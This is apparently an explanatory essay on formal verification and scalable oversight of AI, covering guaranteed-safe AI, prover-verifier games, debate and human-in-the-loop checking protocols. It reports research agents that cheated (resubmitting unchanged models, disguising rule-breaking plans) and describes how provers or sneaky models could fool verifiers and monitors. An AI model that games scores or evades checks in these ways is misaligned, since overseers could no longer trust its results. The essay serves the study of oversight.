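Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that neither paper's approach will produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. His main objection is that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

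He also thinks that most of the threats people worry about are too complicated to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell, which was at the limit of what they could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to show its effects. Even with a good model, people would need data about the body's initial state. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that a proof about the safety of DNA would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

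Some of Dickson's examples also raise the specification problem. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so it is hard to define the misinformation a chatbot must avoid.

Ammann co-wrote the 2024 proposal and wrote the main published reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann accepts that every guarantee depends on a model, but denies that the model has to be exact. The grid proof, for instance, doesn't require predicting which power station will fail. A guarantee can also be probabilistic, such as that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding some limit.

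This answers the objection for systems whose behaviour people can bound, but it is less convincing for new molecules. Nearly every drug would probably fail a check against a model that allowed for every effect biologists can't rule out. Ammann cites a table-tennis robot that trained in a simulation with a simplified model of the bat's rubber. The robot beats most human players, but Ammann acknowledges that nobody has certified how far the simplified model can be from reality. Its success is evidence that rough models can be useful, but it doesn't show that they can support a proof.

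A reader of Dickson's essay objected that he had attacked the wrong target, because proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens does not require simulating a human body. The objection is correct for that narrower property. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, another reader asked how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. A list of forbidden sentences would hardly be enough.

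Dickson expected major help from AI only once it far surpassed people, which would be too late. The results of 2026 suggest he was too pessimistic about software and mathematics. But he had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. He was more doubtful about modelling and specification, and success with proofs in number theory doesn't show that AI can build a reliable model of the liver.

He also asks how a buyer would know that the machine they have is the one the proof describes. Ammann's thesis lists a version of this problem as unsolved.

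### How Safeguarded AI changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. He hoped to demonstrate AI doing safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that verifies the AI's outputs before they take effect.

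In late 2025 the programme dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved £18 million to tools for building models and checking proofs. By May 2026 Ammann, by then its director, considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and now focuses first on cybersecurity.

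ARIA has published far more about its plans than about finished systems. Ammann's thesis describes a common language for models, a database that accepts a theorem only with its proof, and ways for people to inspect what AI agents produce. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections in systems such as power grids. As evidence that verified software can withstand attackers, the thesis cites an earlier American programme in which components including seL4 did so on a helicopter. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also mentions work with industrial partners to deliver more drugs on time, which is a much easier goal to specify than the safety of a new molecule.

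ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the need for earlier results, not to the difficulty of specification. Even so, the change means starting with software, some of which is the kind Dodds considers unusually easy to specify. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore also funds research on how to draw out what people want, show them awkward cases, and let those affected help decide which risks are acceptable.

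### A claimed impossibility theorem

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, claims that nobody can certify AI systems soundly, generally and quickly. Let θ be a system's weights, and let A\*(θ) be a score from 0 to 1 for how well it is aligned, with 1 meaning perfectly. A procedure V examines the system and labels it aligned or unaligned. For a small tolerance δ, the theorem is that no V can have all three of these properties:

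- *Soundness*: if V accepts θ, then A\*(θ) ≥ 1 − δ.
- *Generality*: if A\*(θ) ≥ 1 − δ, then V accepts θ, and the verdict covers every possible input.
- *Tractability*: V's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of θ.

Agarwal lists four conditions for the theorem:

1. Alignment depends only on what a system outputs for each input, and some systems have it while others don't.
2. Two systems can give the same output for every input and still differ in alignment.
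3. The verdict must cover an unlimited range of inputs.
4. V can evaluate the system on only finitely many inputs.

As worded, the first two conditions contradict each other. If alignment depends only on outputs, two systems with identical outputs must be equally aligned. No A\* can meet both conditions, so the theorem is vacuously true, like the altered Riemann hypothesis whose conditions no number could meet. Also, much of the evidence for the second condition concerns systems that behave alike in training but differently afterwards, so their outputs aren't the same for every input.

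Part of the argument holds without the second condition. Deciding exactly whether a neural network has a given property on every input is computationally very hard, even for simple networks. For systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem of 1953 shows that no procedure can always decide this correctly. Agarwal acknowledges that these results are well known.

These impossibility results don't rule out systems that supply their own proofs. Agarwal's verifier V receives no proof and must accept every aligned system to satisfy generality. A proof checker can reject a safe system that arrives without a proof, and Agarwal notes that allowing such rejections makes certification possible again. The fourth condition doesn't fit proof checking either, since Lean can check a proof that n² + n is even for every n without trying every n.

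The results show that, for any sound checker, some safe programs have no proof it would accept. Other safe programs may have proofs that are too long to use. Developers would therefore have to build systems that they can prove safe. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this and expect that the powerful systems people deploy with proofs will generally not be neural networks.

Agarwal separately claims in the introduction that nobody has a formal definition of alignment and that further research won't supply one. This claim matters more for specification. The theorem assumes that such a definition exists, so it neither supports nor refutes the claim.

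### Errors in the model and in the specification

Under guaranteed safe AI, people would still have to write or approve the world model, the safety specification and the acceptable level of risk. They would discover mistakes in the world model and the specification in different ways.

Suppose that two power stations fail together and the grid loses 2 gigawatts. The frequency falls from 49.8 hertz to 49.4, below the limit of 49.5, before the batteries respond. The proof is still valid, but the world model wrongly excluded such a large loss. Instruments would show the frequency falling twice as fast as the model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a monitor that detects such differences and switches to a backup controller. Here the backup would have to act within 1.5 seconds, before the frequency reached the limit.

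Monitoring is useful even when people have a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor helps to check that. One reader of Ammann's reply thought instead that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

A guarantee can also include some doubt about the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong in each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per hour, this lower bound is 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year.

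The formula doesn't include the chance that the specification is wrong. If the controller cuts off a city to keep the frequency above 49.5 Hz, the world model may have predicted the result exactly, so the monitor would find nothing unusual. Somebody has to notice that the city is dark and object. If a drug's side effects take ten years to appear, there might be nothing to notice until then. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for several specifications at once, which helps if at least one of them forbids the harm.

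A gap in the world model can also cause a gap in the specification. If the model doesn't include which customers have power, nobody can express in the model's terms the rule that hospitals must stay connected. The monitor would miss this omission because it compares measurements with the model's predictions, and the model contains no predictions about hospitals.

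## Oversight without a specification written in advance

Self-proving models and guaranteed safe AI both need somebody to write down what counts as correct or safe before the AI starts. Other plans try to avoid this by training the checker on examples, asking people questions as the need arises, or letting AI researchers work towards a score. People still have to supply a substitute for the specification, such as an answer key, a list of questions or a benchmark, and these plans often lose part of the guarantee that a hand-written verifier offers.

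### Training the verifier

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, consider programming tasks that people describe incompletely in ordinary language. They assume that turning these descriptions into formal specifications is impractical. A weak but trusted AI therefore has to learn, from examples labelled with the correct verdict, how to question a stronger AI and decide whether its code does what the description asks.

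Hammond and Adam-Day distinguish two goals for this training. One is to reduce the verifier's average error rate on the kinds of input it will receive. The other is to reduce its error rate on the input where it does worst, which is closer to soundness and is what they would prefer for safety-critical systems. But training can only score the verifier on the examples in its dataset, so even the "worst case" is the worst of those examples. If a verifier rejects all of 1,000 wrong programs in a test, people can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than about 0.3% of wrong programs of the same kind, but a prover that searches for the ones it accepts may still find one every time.

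A *prover–verifier game* rewards a model for fooling the verifier during training, in order to find such exceptions. This training can make the model's answers less accurate. In 2024 Kirchner and others found that a model trained this way got 60% of grade-school mathematics problems right, while a model trained only for correctness got 80%. They called the difference a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to remove it by having one model find the answer and another explain it.

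Suppose that the problem is to find the price of 12 pens when three pens cost $2. The game then works like this:

1. The *solver*, whose training is already finished, works out an answer, $8.
2. The *faithful translator* rewrites the solver's working in a form that is easier to check. It has to keep the answer.
3. The *sneaky translator* also sees the right answer and writes a plausible solution that ends in a wrong one, such as $6.
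4. The verifier gives each solution a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score towards 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and towards 0 if it doesn't.
5. Both translators then train against the improved verifier. The sneaky one earns more when its wrong answers get high scores. The faithful one earns more for high scores when the solver was right, and less when the solver was wrong.

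In the next round, the verifier trains on new solutions from both translators and on solutions from all earlier rounds, so it is less likely to forget old tricks.

Kim and Lee prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium, the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier rejects every wrong solution. Real training only approximates an equilibrium. They ran it with small language models on 16,000 problems and tested the results on 1,024 others:

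| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. The ordinary game may have done so badly partly because its prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. The table covers only how often the answers are right, so it doesn't measure how often the verifier catches wrong ones. The evidence on that is indirect. In the second round, the sneaky translator needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions. Kim and Lee also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

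The answer key is the specification in this game. A solution that reaches $8 through two mistakes that cancel out counts as correct. If the key has errors, as FrontierMath's did, the verifier learns them. Nobody has a key for work beyond human ability, so the verifier would have to apply what it learned from easier problems.

Soundness also depends on the rules of the game. In an earlier version, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides immediately. Hammond and Adam-Day show that, for at least one problem, that game can have an unsound equilibrium, and a sound verifier need not be part of an equilibrium.

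### One AI questioning another

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) have one existing model question another, without further training. The prover picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five claims. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim it finds most doubtful.

Sedoc and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For 77% of the questions, the verifier accepted an answer that the prover had never changed. Of those answers, 84.2% were right, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest. Checking whether an answer was accepted unchanged is therefore a useful way to decide which answers need a closer look, but it doesn't guarantee that an answer is right, and the paper doesn't claim that it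 does.

On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, the difference between accepted and rejected answers disappeared or even reversed for some weaker pairs of models. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to verifiers that didn't know enough about the subject. The researchers could detect the problem because both tests have answer keys. Without a key, an overseer would see the same kind of verdicts whether the verifier was competent or not.

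### Checking a procedure that consults people

Some tasks have no answer key, but people can judge small parts of the work. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of an AI that learns to write long legal contracts. A lawyer can judge each passage, but reading a whole contract to produce one piece of training feedback would cost too much. The paper treats the review as a procedure that consults an *oracle*, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can see, which in this case is human judgement.

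Shamir's theorem about interactive proofs doesn't apply to such procedures because it requires an exact mathematical description of the whole computation. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*, a way around this that adds a second prover.

In a simple version, one AI claims that the review procedure would approve the contract and lists the answer people would give to every question. A second AI looks for a wrong answer in the list. If it disputes that people would accept passage 412, a lawyer reads that passage and decides. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a later result by Brown-Cohen and others showing that, under suitable assumptions, a debate can check any computation of reasonable length with a fixed number of human answers, no matter how many the computation itself would need.

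Debate saves much human time, but people depend on the second AI to find and point out errors. Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate assumes two AIs with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which is truthful. A dishonest debater can also make an argument whose flaw is very hard to find.

### One prover and 200 human answers

Chen, Kalai and Xi show that people can sometimes do without the second AI. Their main assumption is that the procedure is *robust*, meaning that its verdict stays the same even if a small fraction of the human answers change. Suppose that a procedure asks 100,000 questions and that changing up to 1% of the answers never changes the verdict. One of their protocols then works roughly as follows:

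1. The AI runs the whole procedure and records every question and answer.
2. It sends the verifier a *hash* of the list, a short fingerprint that makes it practically impossible to alter an entry later.
3. It proves that it has a list that matches the fingerprint and leads the procedure to approve. The proof is short, so the verifier doesn't have to read the list.
4. The verifier picks 200 entries at random. The AI reveals them, and people answer the same 200 questions.
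5. The verifier accepts only if every answer agrees with the list.

If more than 1% of the listed answers are wrong, the probability that 200 random checks miss all of them is less than 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If no more than 1% are wrong, robustness ensures that the verdict is still right. The theorem states a more cautious soundness error of 1/2. Running the protocol ten times in a row would reduce that to less than 1 in 1,000 and require 2,000 human answers, even for a procedure with a million questions.

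This protocol is sound only against provers with limited computing power, because an unlimited prover could alter the list without changing the fingerprint. The paper also has protocols that are sound against unlimited provers, but they need more human answers if later questions depend on earlier ones.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that no efficient single-prover method works for every procedure that consults an oracle. The contract shows why. If one bad passage out of 1,000 makes the contract worthless, 200 random checks find that passage only a fifth of the time.

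Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making procedures robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That reduces the effect of one careless reviewer, but it doesn't help with this contract. If five people judge each passage, the procedure has 5,000 answers, and changing three of them can reverse the verdict. The procedure is therefore robust to only two changes, or 0.04% of the answers, and the protocol would need all 5,000 human answers (2/0.0004). The method suits verdicts that depend on the overall quality of many parts, as long as the work isn't borderline.

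The AI also needs to know the answers in step 1. If people have to give all 100,000, the protocol saves no time, so the AI would have to predict most of them. Suppose its predictions are wrong for 0.5% of the questions. That is within the 1% limit, so the verdict is right, but the probability that all 200 checks agree is only 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. An honest AI would be rejected nearly two-thirds of the time. The verifier could allow a few disagreements, but it would then need more checks to be equally safe.

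Another of their protocols makes only one query to the oracle, if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. People can convert a database into this form, but human judgement fits it less naturally, because the verifier has to query the polynomial at a random point, which may not correspond to any question a person could understand.

### Where the specification has gone

In all these protocols, both sides know the procedure before they begin. Somebody must have decided which questions to ask and how to combine the answers, so the procedure is itself a specification that leaves some judgments to people. If it asks lawyers about each passage of a contract separately, nobody may notice that passage 12 cancels a protection promised in passage 80. An AI could then honestly prove that the procedure would approve the flawed contract.

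The answers that fill the blanks can also be wrong. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that debate and the single-prover protocols define correctness by human judgements. Robustness protects against scattered mistakes, but if every lawyer overlooks the same new kind of loophole, the protocol counts approving it as correct.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect similar trouble in alignment research. People might have to judge, for example, how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another is *scheming*, or secretly pursuing its own goal. Experts may disagree about this even when it is one small question in a larger assessment. Bowkis and colleagues think dividing up the assessment still helps if each part is easier to judge than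 the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

### When the verifier is a person

Zhang and colleagues have a person act as the verifier and allow for human mistakes. Each application has to supply two numbers. One is q, an upper limit on the probability that a correctly performed check passes a false claim. The other is c, a lower limit on the probability that the person performs the check correctly. The probability that a check passes a false claim in practice is then at most

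1 − c(1 − q).

The person chooses an acceptable risk δ, then multiplies these limits together as checks succeed. They accept the claim once the product is δ or less, and reject it if any check fails or they run out of time. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, however the AI adapts its answers.

Their main example is an organiser who reviews an AI's conference schedule. Before the dialogue starts, the organiser lists every requirement for a conflict-free schedule, such as that sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. The organiser then picks one at random and asks the AI for the relevant entries.

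If there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks one, a random check misses the problem 95% of the time. The random-vector check of a matrix product, by contrast, misses a mistake at most half the time. Suppose that the person performs 95% of checks correctly, δ is 5%, and the AI always answers adequately when its claim is true:

| | Schedule | Matrix product |
|---|---|---|
| Value of q | 0.95 | 0.5 |
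| Successful checks needed | 62 | 5 |
| Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim | 4% | 77% |

The values in the last row fall with more checks because the person may mistakenly reject a true claim at each one. The organiser would do better to go through all 20 requirements once than to make 62 random checks. The method saves work when one easy check has a good chance of exposing any false claim. Somebody has to find such a check, as the designers of program checkers did.

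The simulations in the paper used AI in both roles, so they don't show what c would be for real people. Establishing c would be particularly hard with a very capable AI, because the limit has to hold whatever the AI says, even when it words its answers to confuse the reviewer.

The organiser's list can also be inadequate. The example allows back-to-back sessions, so the schedule could pass every check and still require a speaker to finish in one building at 10:30 and start in another at the same time.

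### AI researchers with a fixed target

People can also set a target and leave the whole research process to AI. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes Claude Opus 4.8 agents that looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open-weight models. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, and sent it to a separate program for scoring.

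The human researchers made the decisions about measurement:

- They chose the ten failures and defined each as a specific behaviour. Sycophancy, for example, meant giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth.
- They picked three to five benchmarks for each failure and tested them before use. They kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents.
- They defined the score as the share of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one that a method closed. They combined benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0, although its ordinary average is 53%.
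- They rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For deception, they closed 85% on average, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced safety researchers. The best-scoring method for every failure also improved results on the hidden benchmark. Most of the improvements also appeared in Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

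The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods but couldn't test and revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat the human and agent results as directly comparable. Giving some agents a human idea to start from didn't improve the results. The choice of measures had more effect. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

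Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), according to a monitor that also ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score by chance. A few disguised plans that broke the rules. None of the reported methods came from these attempts, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, this training had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. This is encouraging for plans to use weaker AI to help align stronger AI. However, the agent was working to improve its Petri results, and the 65% was also measured in Petri.

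In this study, deception meant stating something the model "privately knows to be false when pressured". A model that misled people with carefully chosen true statements would not count as deceptive, so it could still get a good score.

### Research that has to invent its measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that agents have no target when a failure has no benchmark, perhaps because it is rare or has appeared only in the newest models. They suggest building a program that turns a few examples of a new failure into a test for it. People would still have to recognise the examples as failures.

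Sometimes the measure is itself an important result of the research. One example is *performance gap recovered*, a 2023 measure for cases where a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% when it learns from correct answers but 75% when it learns from the weak model's answers. The strong model has then recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that AI agents have outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with a weak one. But people had already come up with the idea that a weak model could stand in for human supervisors, and had chosen a number to measure success.

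Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to propose such measures eventually. They worry that the measures will contain flaws that people find hard to spot, partly because training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve. Any flaw in a measure would carry over to all later research that relies on it, so ten studies that use the same measure could all mislead people in the same way, much as two specification writers can make the same mistake.

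A hidden benchmark helped in the August study because people knew what sycophancy or deception looked like and could choose another test for it. If the measure is new, the hidden test may depend on the same mistaken idea as the measure. In many sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because people might discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous AI.

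Christiano might reply that people can recognise a good measure even if they couldn't have invented it. Researchers could test this by adapting a suggestion from Bowkis and colleagues and using finished research that the AI hasn't seen. Agents would propose measures for the original problem, and reviewers who didn't know how the research turned out would choose between them. The later results would show whether the reviewers had chosen well.

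### Comparing the strategies

| Strategy | What people write | What is guaranteed | How a stronger prover could defeat it | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained verifier | Answer key and training rewards | Nothing beyond measured error rates | Find arguments unlike those in training | Labelling examples |
| Debate | Procedure and questions | Soundness, if an able opponent exposes errors | Hide a flaw that the opponent can't find | A few answers per claim |
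| Single prover with human answers | Procedure and questions | Soundness, if the procedure is robust | Exploit mistakes that most people make | A sample of answers per claim |
| Person as verifier | Exact claim, checks and error limits | False acceptance at most δ, if the limits hold | Confuse the person until the limits fail | Every check |
| AI research towards a score | Failures, benchmarks and score | Nothing beyond measured improvement | Raise the score without fixing the problem | Choosing and testing benchmarks |

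The strategies differ most in when they need people. Trained verifiers and benchmarks require most of the human work at the start and can then handle any number of cases, so a mistake in them affects every case. Debate and human review need people for each claim, which takes more work but gives those people regular chances to notice a badly chosen question.

Overseers could combine the strategies, for example by sending doubtful cases from a trained verifier to human reviewers. The reviewers would need a list of questions that doesn't come from the benchmark used to train the verifier. Otherwise, the reviewers and the verifier would probably miss the same problems.
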